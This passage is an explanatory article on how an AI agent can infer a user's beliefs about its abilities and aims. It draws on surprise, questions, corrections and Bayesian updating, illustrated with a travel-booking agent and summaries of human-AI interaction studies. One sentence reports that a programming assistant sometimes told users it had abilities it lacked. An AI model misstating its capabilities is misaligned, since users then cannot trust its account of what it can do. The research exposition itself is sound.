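# Inferring a User's Beliefs About an AI Agent from Surprise, Questions and Corrections

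## What is an agent estimating when it estimates a user's beliefs about it?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task on someone's behalf and chooses at least some of the steps itself. Anyone who works with one forms beliefs about what it can do, what it knows, what its goals are and what it will probably do next. Together these beliefs make up the user's mental model of the agent. People form such models quickly and mostly without noticing. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) cites the design researcher Donald Norman for the view that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that their usefulness matters more than their accuracy.

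An agent cannot look up a user's mental model of it, but it can estimate that model. The estimate is called a second-order model because it is the agent's model of the user's model of the agent. The name comes from psychology, where a theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes. Working out what a person believes about the weather takes a first-order theory of mind, while working out what that person believes about oneself takes a second-order one. The boundary is not always clear. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) classes as first-order a system that estimated whether a child thought a robot was listening, because the system treated the robot's attention as a plain fact. By that standard, a belief about whether an agent has a password would also be first-order. It is simpler to call the agent's estimate second-order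 whenever the user's belief is about the agent.

### What the user wants and what the user believes

Suppose an agent that books business travel can search public fares but cannot open the user's company travel account, which holds the employer's negotiated rates. The agent chooses the cheapest flight it finds. The user may think that it can open the account or that it cannot, and may think that it seeks the lowest price or the shortest journey. Four things are easy to confuse here.

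| | In the travel example | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | To be in Lisbon by noon on Tuesday, within budget | part of $\mathcal{M}^H$ |
| What the user believes about the world | The airport train is on strike | part of $\mathcal{M}^*_h$ |
| What the user believes about the agent | It can open the company account | $\mathcal{M}^R_h$ |
| What the agent estimates about that belief | The user probably thinks it can open the account | $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h$ |

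The symbols follow *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022), which sorts research on human-AI interaction by whose model each study uses and what that model describes. The superscript marks what the model describes, and the lower-case subscript marks the party that holds it. H is the human, R (for "robot") is any AI agent, and the star is the task as a whole. A party's model of itself has no subscript, so $\mathcal{M}^R$ is the agent's own model of its abilities and aims. The paper leaves out deeper nesting and has no symbol for the agent's estimate of $\mathcal{M}^R_h$. The tilde comes from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024).

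The last row can be wrong while the third is right. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks its user overrates it will keep explaining limits the user already knows.

The first row matters even to an agent that cares only about the third, because people phrase their wishes to suit the agent they think they have. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) describe a user who asks a household robot for tea and tells it to fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and brew them. The robot cannot climb ladders, so it can't carry out this plan, but the plan is fairly good evidence that the user believes it can climb. The plan also suggests that the user wants the good leaves, which the request for tea didn't mention.

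*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a starker case. An agent can press one of two switches; one leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has the switches mixed up, and so writes a reward function (a score for the agent to maximise) that favours the wrong switch. No reward function that the supervisor would approve can bring the agent to the safe state. An agent that took the reward at face value would misread what the supervisor wants because it had missed the supervisor's false belief. The travel agent runs a milder form of the same risk. A user who wants a short journey, and thinks the agent is already looking for one, will not mention journey time, just like a user who doesn't care about it.

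### Beliefs about abilities, aims and next steps

Sreedharan and colleagues define an agent's model as the facts that can hold, the actions open to the agent with their preconditions and effects, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. These parts give a way to sort a user's beliefs about the agent. Capability beliefs concern the actions and their preconditions, such as whether the agent has the login it needs to open the account. Intent beliefs concern the goal and the costs, such as whether the agent gives more weight to an extra hour in an airport than to fifty dollars.

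Mistakes about what the agent can access and mistakes about its goal cause different problems. A user who believes the agent has opened the company account takes the fare on the screen for the negotiated rate and pays it, although the account has a cheaper one. A user who believes the agent is looking for the shortest journey sees eleven hours and two stops, concludes that nothing quicker exists, and perhaps cancels the trip. Explaining that the agent has no login would help the first user but not the second, who needs to know that it ranked flights by price. Users can also underrate the agent. Someone who has learned that it can't open the account may assume that it can't see public fares either, and search for flights by hand. Nothing visibly goes wrong in that case, so the agent has little evidence of the mistake.

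Capability errors seem to turn up in real use. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 Python-related conversations with a chat assistant that could not browse the web, run code or remember earlier sessions. In 450 of them, a prompt presupposed something the assistant lacked, and in 221 of these the missing ability was internet access. The assistant explicitly refused in only 30.7% of the 450, so many users got no clear sign of the limit. O'Brien and colleagues stress that these are counts of presuppositions. A user who pastes a link may believe the assistant can open it, or may be testing whether it can. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and many assistants can now open links. This changes which beliefs are false but doesn't make the assistants' limits easier to see.

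When the assistant refused to decode a cipher, one user in those logs insisted that it could and that it should get on with it. Zahedi and colleagues can represent this user's beliefs because they separate what the user thinks the agent believes it can do ($\mathcal{M}^R_h$) from what the user thinks it can actually do (part of $\mathcal{M}^*_h$). Most research assumes that the two are the same, which usually does little harm. But if the travel agent says it has no account access, and the user is sure the IT department enabled it last week, the agent's statement changes only what the user thinks the agent believes.

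Gero and colleagues divide mental models along other lines. They studied Passcode, a game in which an agent called WordBot gives one-word hints and a human guesses the target word, and they arrived at three components:

- global behaviour, meaning how the agent plays over the long run, including whether it remembers past rounds;
- knowledge distribution, meaning which topics it knows about;
- local behaviour, meaning what individual outputs are like, for instance whether a hint may be an antonym.

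Global behaviour and knowledge distribution are mostly about capability, while local behaviour is close to an expectation about the agent's next action. Intent is missing because both players in the word-guessing game obviously want the human to guess the word. Users of an AI travel agent, however, have to work out its aim.

In an online study with 89 players, Gero and colleagues found that those who won less often overestimated WordBot's abilities. They believed more strongly than the winners that it adjusted its hints to wrong guesses (a mean rating of 4.6, against 3.9) and that it remembered earlier games (4.4 against 3.6). WordBot rarely adjusted its hints and did not remember earlier games. The study does not show whether a better mental model helped people win or winning improved their mental model. People who played ten rounds understood WordBot no better than people who played five,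 so an agent should not assume that its user's beliefs have improved just because time has passed.

The agent also needs an accurate picture of itself. WordBot used a knowledge base with many facts about Paris, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". If WordBot had compared its users' beliefs with its own specification, it would have marked some correct beliefs as errors.

A user predicts an agent's next action by reasoning from their other beliefs about it, and that reasoning can fail even when the beliefs are true. Zahedi and colleagues point out that a human and an agent with the same information may still reach different decisions, because they differ in how well they can reason with it. A user may know that the agent has no account access and is looking for the cheapest fare, and still be surprised when it proposes an airport two hours away. The user has no false belief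 about the agent's abilities or aims, but didn't think of the other airport.

### Signals, and why an agent would infer rather than ask

A signal is anything the user does, or fails to do, that is more likely under some beliefs about the agent than under others. Five kinds are useful. The user may ask a question, such as why the agent did not use the company rate. The user may show surprise, for example when the agent requests a card number it could have taken from the account. The user may intervene by stopping the agent as it is about to pay, or correct it by swapping the flight it chose for a faster, more expensive one. Finally, the user may delay. If they take half a minute to approve a booking, they may doubt the agent, or they may just be on the phone.

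An agent could instead ask users directly what they believe about it, but Brooks and Szafir call this intrusive and potentially inefficient, and few travellers would answer a questionnaire about the agent before every booking. Their answers may also be inaccurate. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes that people generally find it hard to report their beliefs about the nature of AI systems accurately, though "can it open my account?" is surely easier to answer than whether a machine has intentions.

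Users do not know which of their beliefs are worth reporting, so Mechergui and Sreedharan expect direct questions about goals to fail. If a robot asks whether tea is all the user needs, the user will never think to add that it must contain water, because tea without water does not occur to them. A user who takes account access for granted likewise won't think to mention it. The agent can ask about the account by name, but only if it already suspects the belief, and asking suggests to the user that access is in doubt. It therefore makes sense to ask one specific question after a sign that the user may hold such a belief, but not to ask every time.

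The agent also cannot count on users to find out for themselves what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues saw some users ask the assistant about its abilities, and in some cases the assistant claimed abilities it lacked.

### Open-loop and closed-loop estimation

Because no signal is conclusive, the agent's estimate is a probability distribution, which lists the beliefs the user might hold and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. The travel agent has four combinations to consider, since the user can hold either view about the account with either view about the aim. The probabilities the agent assigns before an event are called the prior.

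Suppose the user writes "put it on the company account". For each combination of beliefs, the agent estimates the likelihood, which is how probable that message would be from a user who held them. The message is quite probable from a user who thinks the agent has access to the account, and improbable but possible from one who doesn't, since people type things out of habit. Whether the user thinks the agent is looking for low prices or short journeys hardly affects how probable the message is. Probability therefore shifts towards the combinations that include access, while the balance between price and journey time barely changes within each view of the account. The updated probabilities are the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next event, so an agent that repeats this process through a conversation has a running estimate of the user's beliefs.

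An agent can also revise its estimate without any signal from the user, by working out what the user should have concluded from what they have seen. Brooks and Szafir call this open-loop modelling, a term from control engineering, where a heater that runs on a timer is open-loop. If the screen has shown the words "public fares only", an open-loop travel agent shifts probability towards "the user thinks I have no access". This works only if the agent knows what the user noticed and what they believed at the start, and often it knows neither. A closed-loop agent makes the same prediction but, like a heater with a thermostat, corrects it using feedback, in this case what the user does. If a user who scrolled past the notice asks for the company account, the agent shifts probability back towards "the user thinks I have access".

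Brooks and Szafir tested whether ordinary behaviour carries information about a user's beliefs in an online study of 102 people, who steered a character across a grid past a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased the participant. The experimenters told people which behaviour to expect and checked that they had understood, so they knew the true belief in every trial. From the participants' moves alone, the method picked the right belief 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused the stationary robot with the fixed-goal robot, both of which are safe to pass closely, or the random robot with the chaser, which are not. Watching a user cannot distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same behaviour. The method also assumed that the user's belief stayed constant during the trial, which is seldom true of someone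 learning how an agent works.

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a learner that both predicts and corrects. Participants taught it a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The learner kept its own guess at the rule and an estimate of what the teacher thought it had grasped. To make that estimate, it maintained several candidate models of the teacher, which differed in how far the teacher relied on a mental shortcut, and gave more weight to those that predicted the cards the teacher placed. When its knowledge differed from what the teacher appeared to think it knew, it pointed out the difference, saying that the teacher seemed to want it to know the rule was about shape, but that fill was still possible.

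Across 30 people, teachers placed more informative cards after such remarks than after two-part remarks from either of two comparison learners, which had no model of the teacher. Sessions took about the same time with each learner, and many participants could not tell the learners apart. The experiment measured whether the estimate improved the teaching, not whether it matched what the teachers privately thought the learner knew. The experimenters could check this only in simulation, where they had built the teacher themselves. There, the learner ended up assigning a probability of 0.99 to the right model of a biased teacher.

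## How does one observed action change the estimate?

A closed-loop agent has to turn each thing the user does into a shift of probability between beliefs, and Bayes' rule fixes the size of that shift. Let $m$ stand for one candidate mental model, such as "the agent can open the company account", $s$ for the situation, and $a$ for what the user does in it. Then

$$P(m \mid s, a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(a \mid s, m')\,P(m')}$$

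$P(m)$ is the prior and $P(a \mid s, m)$ is the likelihood. The denominator adds up the prior times the likelihood for all the candidates, so that the new probabilities sum to one. The arithmetic is easy, but the likelihood is hard to determine because the agent has to work out how someone with a particular belief about it would behave.

### Choosing as if the agent will do what the user expects

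Brooks and Szafir get the likelihood from a noisily rational user, meaning a modelled user who picks better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. They took the rule from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out what people want from what they do:

$$P(a \mid s, m) = \frac{e^{Q(s,m,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,m,a')}}$$

$Q$ is the value of an action to the user. Because the rule uses the exponential of the value, a slightly better action is slightly more likely and a much better one is nearly certain. The value itself is

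$$Q(s,m,a) = \sum_{b} P(b \mid s, m)\Big[R(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V(s',m)\Big]$$

Here $b$ is something the agent might do next, and $P(b \mid s,m)$ is how probable a user with mental model $m$ thinks it is. $R$ is the immediate reward, $T$ is the chance of ending up in situation $s'$, $V$ is the value of the best option from there, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for a little less. The formula doesn't include what the agent will really do, because the user plans around what they expect it to do.

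Ordinary actions are informative because they depend on what a person believes. Brooks and Szafir give the example of people walking past a robotic arm that is putting objects into a box. Someone who is sure that the arm will stay near the box takes the short path and narrowly misses it. Someone who thinks it might swing off to a new task walks further round. Both want to get to the other side, and neither is trying to communicate with the robot, but they take different paths because they expect different things of the arm.

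*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) calls a model that predicts people's choices a "forward model" and one that infers mental states from behaviour an "inverse model". The choice rule is a forward model, and Bayes' rule turns it into an inverse one.

### What a discount code is worth as evidence

Suppose the travel agent shows a fare, and the user has a discount code that works on public fares. A user who thinks the agent cannot open the company account expects to pay the public fare, so the code would save money. Say this user pastes it in with probability 0.6. A user who thinks the agent can open the account expects the negotiated rate, which the code doesn't reduce, and pastes it in with probability 0.1. The numbers in this example are made up.

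If the agent starts from even odds, pasting raises the probability of "thinks it cannot" from 0.5 to 0.86:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

If the user doesn't paste the code, the probability falls to 0.31. This is weaker evidence than pasting it would be, because many people who think the agent lacks access still wouldn't paste the code.

Now suppose that in half of cases, whether a user pastes the code has nothing to do with their beliefs about the agent. Some people paste codes out of habit, and others never notice the box. If users paste with probability 0.5 in these cases, the two likelihoods move closer together, to 0.55 and 0.30, and pasting raises the probability only to 0.65.

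| What the user does | Likelihood if the user thinks it cannot | Likelihood if the user thinks it can | Ratio | New probability of "thinks it cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes the code | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.86 |
| Doesn't paste it | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Pastes it, half of behaviour random | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Doesn't paste it, half of behaviour random | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

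The fourth column gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how reliable a signal is. The agent multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds, so a ratio of 6 turns even odds into six to one. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, however striking the behaviour. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the agent learns.

The ratio depends on the question. The pasted code, like a request to use the company account, is evidence about access but hardly about price or journey time. Even a reliable signal doesn't always settle the question. If the agent had initially put the odds at nine to one that the user believed it had access, the pasted code would raise the probability of "thinks it cannot" from 0.10 to only 0.40.

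The exponential rule already allows for mistakes, but mostly ones that lose little value. When there are two options, the odds of choosing the first are $e$ raised to the difference in value. A probability of 0.6 therefore means that pasting is worth about 0.4 more than not pasting, and a probability of 0.1 means that it is worth about 2.2 less. If it were worth 10 less, the odds against it would be about 22,000 to one. An agent using only the exponential rule would treat such an action as near proof that the user believed something else, although the user may just have been distracted. Assuming that half of behaviour is random prevents this. Each likelihood then stays between 0.25 and 0.75, so the likelihood ratio from a single choice between pasting and not pasting cannot exceed 3.

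The method in *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which infers users' motivations from their everyday interactions, tends to overinterpret what they do. One participant thought its insights read as "dramatized".

### Testing the rule on a grid

Brooks and Szafir tested the update in their grid game. Participants first learned which of four ways the robot would move by reading a description, playing a practice round and predicting the robot's next step in a sample position. Anyone who predicted wrongly went back to the description and tried again. Participants then completed five trials with that robot. A collision restarted the trial, and the analysis included only successful attempts.

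The choice rule also needs numbers for how much people care about reaching the goal and how much they dislike extra moves. Brooks and Szafir chose the values that made the moves of 10 of their 102 participants most probable, and used the other 92 participants for testing. The values were 30 points for reaching the goal, a penalty of 3 points per move and a discount of 0.95. An option that is better by 3 points is then about twenty times as likely to be chosen as the alternative, so the modelled players rarely pick the worse one.

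For each trial, the method started with equal probabilities for the four beliefs and multiplied in the likelihood of every move. The right belief ranked first in 45.2% of cases, and it was in the top two in 78.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the top answer was wrong, the right belief ranked second about 61% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

Likelihood ratios explain why the method so often confused the stationary robot with the fixed-goal one, and the random one with the chaser. A robot on a known route is about as easy to get past as one that doesn't move, so people make much the same moves around both, and the ratio for each move is close to 1. Observing more of these moves would improve the estimate only slowly. The agent needs a situation in which the two beliefs favour different actions. For instance, the fixed-goal robot was heading for the participant's starting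 square, so lingering there would have been fine with a stationary robot but not with this one. However, participants were trying to reach the other side and had little reason to linger.

People may think in coarse categories rather than on a continuous scale. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, trained a neural network to sort a robot's movements into a few patterns, such as merging left or staying in lane, and to predict its next moves from the pattern. A second network described the same movements on a continuous scale. The researchers showed 22 people short clips and asked them to predict the robot's next three moves from five different positions. The first network's predictions were closer to theirs in both a driving scene and an obstacle course.

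This result fits the grid findings, but the discrete network may simply be the better predictor rather than the more humanlike one. Both networks learned from the robot's real movements, and when Parekh and colleagues tried them on recordings of traffic, the discrete one was also better at predicting where the cars went. The traffic test had no human predictions to compare with.

The inference was easier in the grid experiment than it would be for a working agent. The formula multiplies likelihoods for a single $m$, so it assumes that beliefs stay fixed, and the practice round made that plausible. The experimenters also knew that one of their four candidates was correct. A working agent's list may leave out the truth, and the probabilities in Bayes' rule still add up to one when it does. The travel agent could therefore become confident that its user thinks it has no account access when the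 user really thinks the agent has access but forgot to log in.

Third, every participant had correct beliefs about the robot. An agent most needs to detect false beliefs, and a user who holds one keeps seeing the agent do things they didn't expect. Closed-loop estimation, which Brooks and Szafir leave to future work, could track how such a user's belief changes.

### When the agent doesn't know what the user wants

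So far the agent has known the user's goal. If it doesn't, it can assign a probability to each combination of goal and belief, then sum over goals to get the probability of each belief, or over beliefs to get the probability of each goal. Contrary to what they expected, Brooks and Szafir found that allowing for people's beliefs about the robot did not clearly make it easier to tell which of three goal squares people were heading for. A simpler method, which assumed that everyone treated the robot as a fixed obstacle, did slightly better early in a trial and slightly worse later. The direction of travel was probably enough to identify the goal, since beliefs about the robot only affected the path for a few steps around it.

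In other tasks, an action can imply opposite beliefs depending on what the user wants. For *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) recruited 400 people to play a game in which they could let a drone choose where to fly or give up points to choose for themselves. Half thought another player controlled the drone, and half thought a robot did. After each round, participants rated how capable the drone was, how inclined it was to take risks, and how much they trusted it.

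In the robot group, people who rated the drone as more capable delegated to it more often. The effect of thinking that the drone takes risks depended on what the person would have chosen. In the fitted model, going from complete disagreement to complete agreement that it takes risks divides the odds of delegating by about six for people who would have chosen the cautious option themselves, and multiplies them by about nine for those who would have taken the risk. (In one of the three tasks, the choice was between a wide map and an accurate one.) If the agent knows its user is cautious, delegation is therefore decent evidence that the user thinks the agent is cautious too. If it doesn't know what the user prefers, the two effects largely cancel out and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

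These figures show how ratings correlated with choices. Xie and colleagues did not try to infer anyone's beliefs from their choices. They also found that trust had an effect that the capability and risk ratings did not explain, so an agent that considers only capability and intent will misread some decisions.

*Behavior Latticing* reports a case with the same ambiguity. One participant said she would find the agent's proposed actions helpful, but her experience with other systems made her doubt that it could carry them out. If she had turned down the proposals without comment, an agent that took this to mean she didn't want them would have stopped offering help she would have liked.

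### Getting the likelihoods without a grid

On a small grid, a program can compute the value of every move under every belief. *MindZero* (2026) gives two reasons why this is not possible in realistic settings. The number of mental states a user might have is unlimited, and to compute the likelihood under each one, the program must plan ahead as if it had that mental state. *MindZero* avoids both problems by training a multimodal language model to output plausible mental states and their probabilities directly, without applying Bayes' rule to each one.

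Other methods keep the rule and approximate the likelihood. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020) generates sample actions from a hypothetical mental state and measures how similar they are to what the user did. *AutoToM* (2025) asks a language model whether an utterance is likely or unlikely given a belief and a goal. That would work for the travel agent, which receives messages rather than moves on a grid. But the answer depends on the assumptions in the prompt. In the *AutoToM* prompt, one assumption is that when speakers mean to help, an utterance is unlikely unless it reflects what they believe. A user who asks for the company rate just to see whether the agent can get it would then look like someone who believes it can.

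In their card-sorting study, Callaghan and colleagues test candidate models of the teacher more simply, by checking whether each one predicts the right card. Their learner needed several cards to detect that the teacher was relying on a mental shortcut. In simulation, it ended with a probability of 0.9 on the right model of a teacher who used no such shortcuts. But the simulated teachers came from the learner's own list of candidates and behaved exactly as the list described. People don't behave that predictably, so the 0.9 is not really comparable with the 45.2%.

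The agent also needs to know what users expect it to do, which is the term $P(b \mid s, m)$ in the value formula. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) model a user who watches an AI player move and updates a guess about its goal by Bayes' rule. They allow that people may expect an AI player to move as a person would, with detours, instead of taking the best route. To capture this, they trained a neural network to imitate 190 people who each played 30 navigation games.

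In experiments with nearly 1,000 people in total, Yu and colleagues found that their model captured people's beliefs about the AI's goal more accurately, and that AI players trained with it worked better with human partners. The model is open-loop, but it could supply the prior for a closed-loop update.

### Reading beliefs from gameplay

Games give a richer record of a user's actions than a walk past a robot does. Villareale and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, argue that this record can reveal players' mental models without interrupting them with surveys. Their example is Hey Robot, a party game in which players try to make a smart speaker say a particular word without saying it themselves. A player's question shows what they think will work. To get the word "flying", one player asked how a bird travels. After some failures, players decided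 the speaker was picking out keywords and began phrasing their questions like web searches. To get "Jurassic Park", for example, they asked which film Richard Attenborough had been in during the '90s.

Villareale and Zhu call their analysis preliminary. It covers a single game session, and they interpreted the questions themselves, without computing probabilities or independently measuring what the players believed. The example still fits the choice rule, because a web-search question makes somewhat more sense from someone who thinks the speaker matches keywords than from someone who thinks it understands whole sentences.

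A larger follow-up, *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is* (Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu, 2022), relied less on the play itself. It studied ten pairs of players in a drawing game where one player sketched a secret word and the other had to guess it before a neural network did. The researchers read the drawings alongside what players said during the game and in interviews after each match. They found the interviews particularly helpful for seeing how players' ideas about the network had developed. In one pair, one partner held throughout that the network reasoned by deduction and learned from earlier images. The other first thought that it used pattern recognition and ended up thinking that it narrowed its guesses with a confidence score. Because the two had played the same matches as a team, a researcher with only the record of those matches could hardly have told their views apart.

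Players also experimented. One pair sketched in the corners of the canvas to find out whether a drawing's position affected the network. Under the choice rule, a sketch in the corner would count as evidence that the player expected it to beat the network, when the player really wanted to learn whether it would. Villareale and Zhu see this freedom to experiment as an advantage of games, because in medicine or lending, where mistakes have serious consequences, people stick to what they know is safe. An agent that handles real bookings will therefore observe fewer experiments that it could mistake for evidence of beliefs, but also less varied behaviour. Even in the drawing game, the researchers asked pairs who had found a winning strategy not to use it in the next match, partly to observe more behaviour.

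## What does a "why not" question reveal about the plan the user expected?

A "why not" question states part of the plan the user expected, which moves and clicks show only indirectly. Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent, "Why not the direct flight at the company rate?" That flight is the foil, the alternative the user has in mind, like B in "why A rather than B?" The foil makes sense only if the agent has certain abilities and aims, so the agent can work out which ones the user would have to believe it has.

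### Turning questions into constraints

Most research on foils comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. The program works from a planning model, made up of the same initial state, goal, actions and costs that define an agent's model. A state $s$ is the set of facts that hold at one moment. If the preconditions of an action $a$ hold, the action adds some facts and deletes others:

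$$s' = (s \cup \text{add}(a)) \setminus \text{del}(a)$$

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less. In the travel agent's model, the action "book at the company rate" has the precondition "has account access". The initial state doesn't include that fact and no action adds it, so no valid plan includes this action.

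In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions about such plans, 157 of them "why" questions. They sorted 151 into seven types. Each type has a foil that they could express as a constraint, a condition that a new plan has to meet.

| The user asks why the plan... | Questions | Constraint on the new plan | Travel example |
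|---|---|---|---|
| includes an action | 75 | Leave it out | Why change planes in Madrid? |
| has one action at a certain point rather than another | 35 | Do the other one there | Why pay now instead of comparing hotels? |
| leaves out an action | 17 | Include it | Why not use the company rate? |
| puts two actions in a certain order | 10 | Reverse them | Why book the hotel before the flight? |
| has an action outside a time window | 6 | Allow it only inside the window | Why fly outside working hours? |
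| has an action at a certain time | 6 | Move it earlier or later | Why leave at six and not after eight? |
| has no such action in a time window | 2 | Do it inside the window | Why is there no flight on Monday? |

The other 17 were "how" and "what" questions, or concerned something other than the plan, such as the animation.

Their system answers a question by adding the constraint to the planning model, running the planner again and letting the user compare the two plans. In their main example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to deliver two pallets. Jerry delivers both, although Tom passes one of them early on, and the user asks why Tom doesn't load it. The system gives the loading action an extra effect, a marker recording that Tom has done it, and adds the marker to the goal, so every valid plan must now include the action. The new plan takes 23.5 time units instead of 20.0,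 so the user can see that their idea would make the plan 3.5 units longer.

A plan can include the action the user asked about and still not be what the user meant. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019) forced Tom to load the pallet at the point where he had originally driven off. In the resulting plan, he loads it, puts it straight back down and leaves Jerry to deliver it. They doubted that any constraint could guarantee that the user's action would be useful. Krarup and colleagues later wrote a constraint that requires a chain of effects from the action to a goal. When the question was why Tom doesn't set up a particular shelf, the planner had first found a plan that takes 23.0 time units, but setting up the shelf achieves nothing in it. With the stricter constraint, the plan takes 29.0.

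### Which beliefs would make the foil a good plan?

The same foil is also evidence about the user. Someone who asks why the agent didn't do something probably has a mental model of the agent in which it could have done it, with a result at least as good as the actual plan. Write $m$ for a candidate mental model, $\phi$ for the foil, $\pi_R$ for the agent's plan and $C_m$ for the cost of a plan according to $m$. The candidate passes if

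$$\min_{\pi \text{ containing } \phi} C_m(\pi) \;\le\; C_m(\pi_R)$$

The left side is the lowest cost of any plan that is valid in $m$ and contains the foil. If no such plan exists, the candidate fails. The agent has to search for this plan because the user has described only part of it. A pointless extra action usually raises a plan's cost, so the test mostly excludes plans like the one in which Tom puts the pallet back.

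The agent should first run this test on its own model. If the foil is valid there and more efficient than the agent's plan, the user has found a better plan, and the question is weak evidence of a false belief. Krarup and colleagues expect some such questions from experts who know the field well enough to improve on the planner's solution.

Suppose the travel agent has proposed a public fare of \$280, with two stops and eleven hours of travel. The direct flight takes three hours and costs \$420 at the public fare. The agent can't see the company rate, but what matters is what the user expects it to be, say \$250. Four models are worth testing:

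- No access needed: the user has never thought of the company rate as something that requires access to an account.
- Has access: the user knows about the requirement and thinks the agent meets it.
- Travel time counts: the user knows that the agent has no access, but thinks it treats each hour of travel as a cost of \$20.
- Same as the agent's: the user's model is correct, and they forgot about the access requirement when they asked.

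The table applies the test and then Bayes' rule, using made-up priors and likelihoods. The agent starts out fairly confident that the user's model is correct because the screen says "public fares only".

| User's model of the agent | Does the foil pass? | Prior | Likelihood of the question | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access needed | Yes, \$250 against \$280 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
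| Has access | Yes, \$250 against \$280 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Travel time counts | No, the agent can't book it | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Same as the agent's | No, the agent can't book it | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

A strict test would eliminate the last two models, but giving them a small likelihood allows for people who forget a step. The "travel time counts" model also fits the wording badly. Under that model, the direct flight at the public fare has a total cost of \$480, against \$500 for the agent's choice, so the user could have asked "Why not the direct flight?" without mentioning the company.

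If the user expects a company rate of \$350, an agent that cares only about price would be right to prefer its own \$280 fare, even with access, so "no access needed" and "has access" both fail. The foil passes only if the user thinks that the agent can get the company rate and that it counts travel time (\$410 against \$500). The same question is then evidence about both a capability belief and an intent belief. The agent may not know which case it is in, because it doesn't know what rate the user has in mind.

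The agent can also distinguish the models about access by asking, "Whose login did you expect me to use for the company account?" A user who thought no access was needed will probably be puzzled, one who thinks the agent has access will name a login, and one who forgot will say so. The user learns from the question that a login is required, so the agent can't use it twice. To find out about travel time, the agent could ask whether the user would have expected it to choose the direct flight at \$420. The word "expected" matters because a user may want the shorter journey while knowing that the agent looks for the lowest price.

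### Repairing the user's model

Once the agent has an idea of what the user believes, it can choose an explanation to match. Model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and colleagues introduced in 2017, explains a plan by changing the user's model of the agent's task until the plan makes sense in it. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) defines the problem as a triple of the agent's optimal plan, the agent's model and the user's model. A solution is a set of facts to add to the user's model and a set to remove from it, all consistent with the agent's model, so that the plan becomes optimal in the user's model too. In the notation of Zahedi and colleagues, the explanation brings the user's model, $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, closer to the agent's model, $\mathcal{M}^R$.

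Suppose again that the user expects a company rate of \$250. If the user thinks no access is needed, they are missing a precondition, and the agent should say that company bookings require account access. A user who knows about this requirement but thinks the agent has access only needs to be told that it doesn't. The agent doesn't have to explain other actions or fares in either case.

The original method assumes that the agent knows the human's model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a 2018 variant for agents that don't know it, which looks for an explanation that works for several possible models. "I'd need access to the company account, and I don't have it" is such an explanation, because it corrects both a user who thought the agent had access and one who thought it didn't need access. So an agent can often explain itself before it has settled on an estimate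 of the user's model. But if the user just accepts the explanation, the agent still doesn't know which mistake they made.

### Placing the user among simpler versions of the agent's model

Four candidates are manageable for one booking, but a realistic planning model contains too many facts to list the possible misunderstandings by hand. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, generate the candidates by leaving facts out of the agent's own model. For example, dropping the fact "battery above 75%" removes it from the states and from the preconditions of every action that mentions it. The resulting models form a lattice, with the agent's own model at the bottom and the most naive one at the top, and each step up drops one more fact. With $n$ facts that the user might not know about, there are up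 to $2^n$ models.

In one example, a rover on Mars plans to return to its lander and recharge before it samples a rock, but the operator expected it to drive straight to the rock. The algorithm keeps only the six models in which the operator's expected plan, called the foil, would work. Removing a fact from a model never adds an obstacle, so a foil that works in one model also works in every simpler one. A foil can therefore rule out a model for overestimating what the user knows, but not for underestimating it.

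The algorithm then uses the most naive models that remain, because an explanation that defeats the foil in a naive model also defeats it in the more detailed ones. This is a cautious way to choose an explanation, but as an estimate of the user's beliefs, it tends to understate what they know. The agent would need a prior or some other signal to correct for that.

To keep explanations short, the algorithm finds out for each missing fact which foils would fail if the user knew it. At each step it chooses

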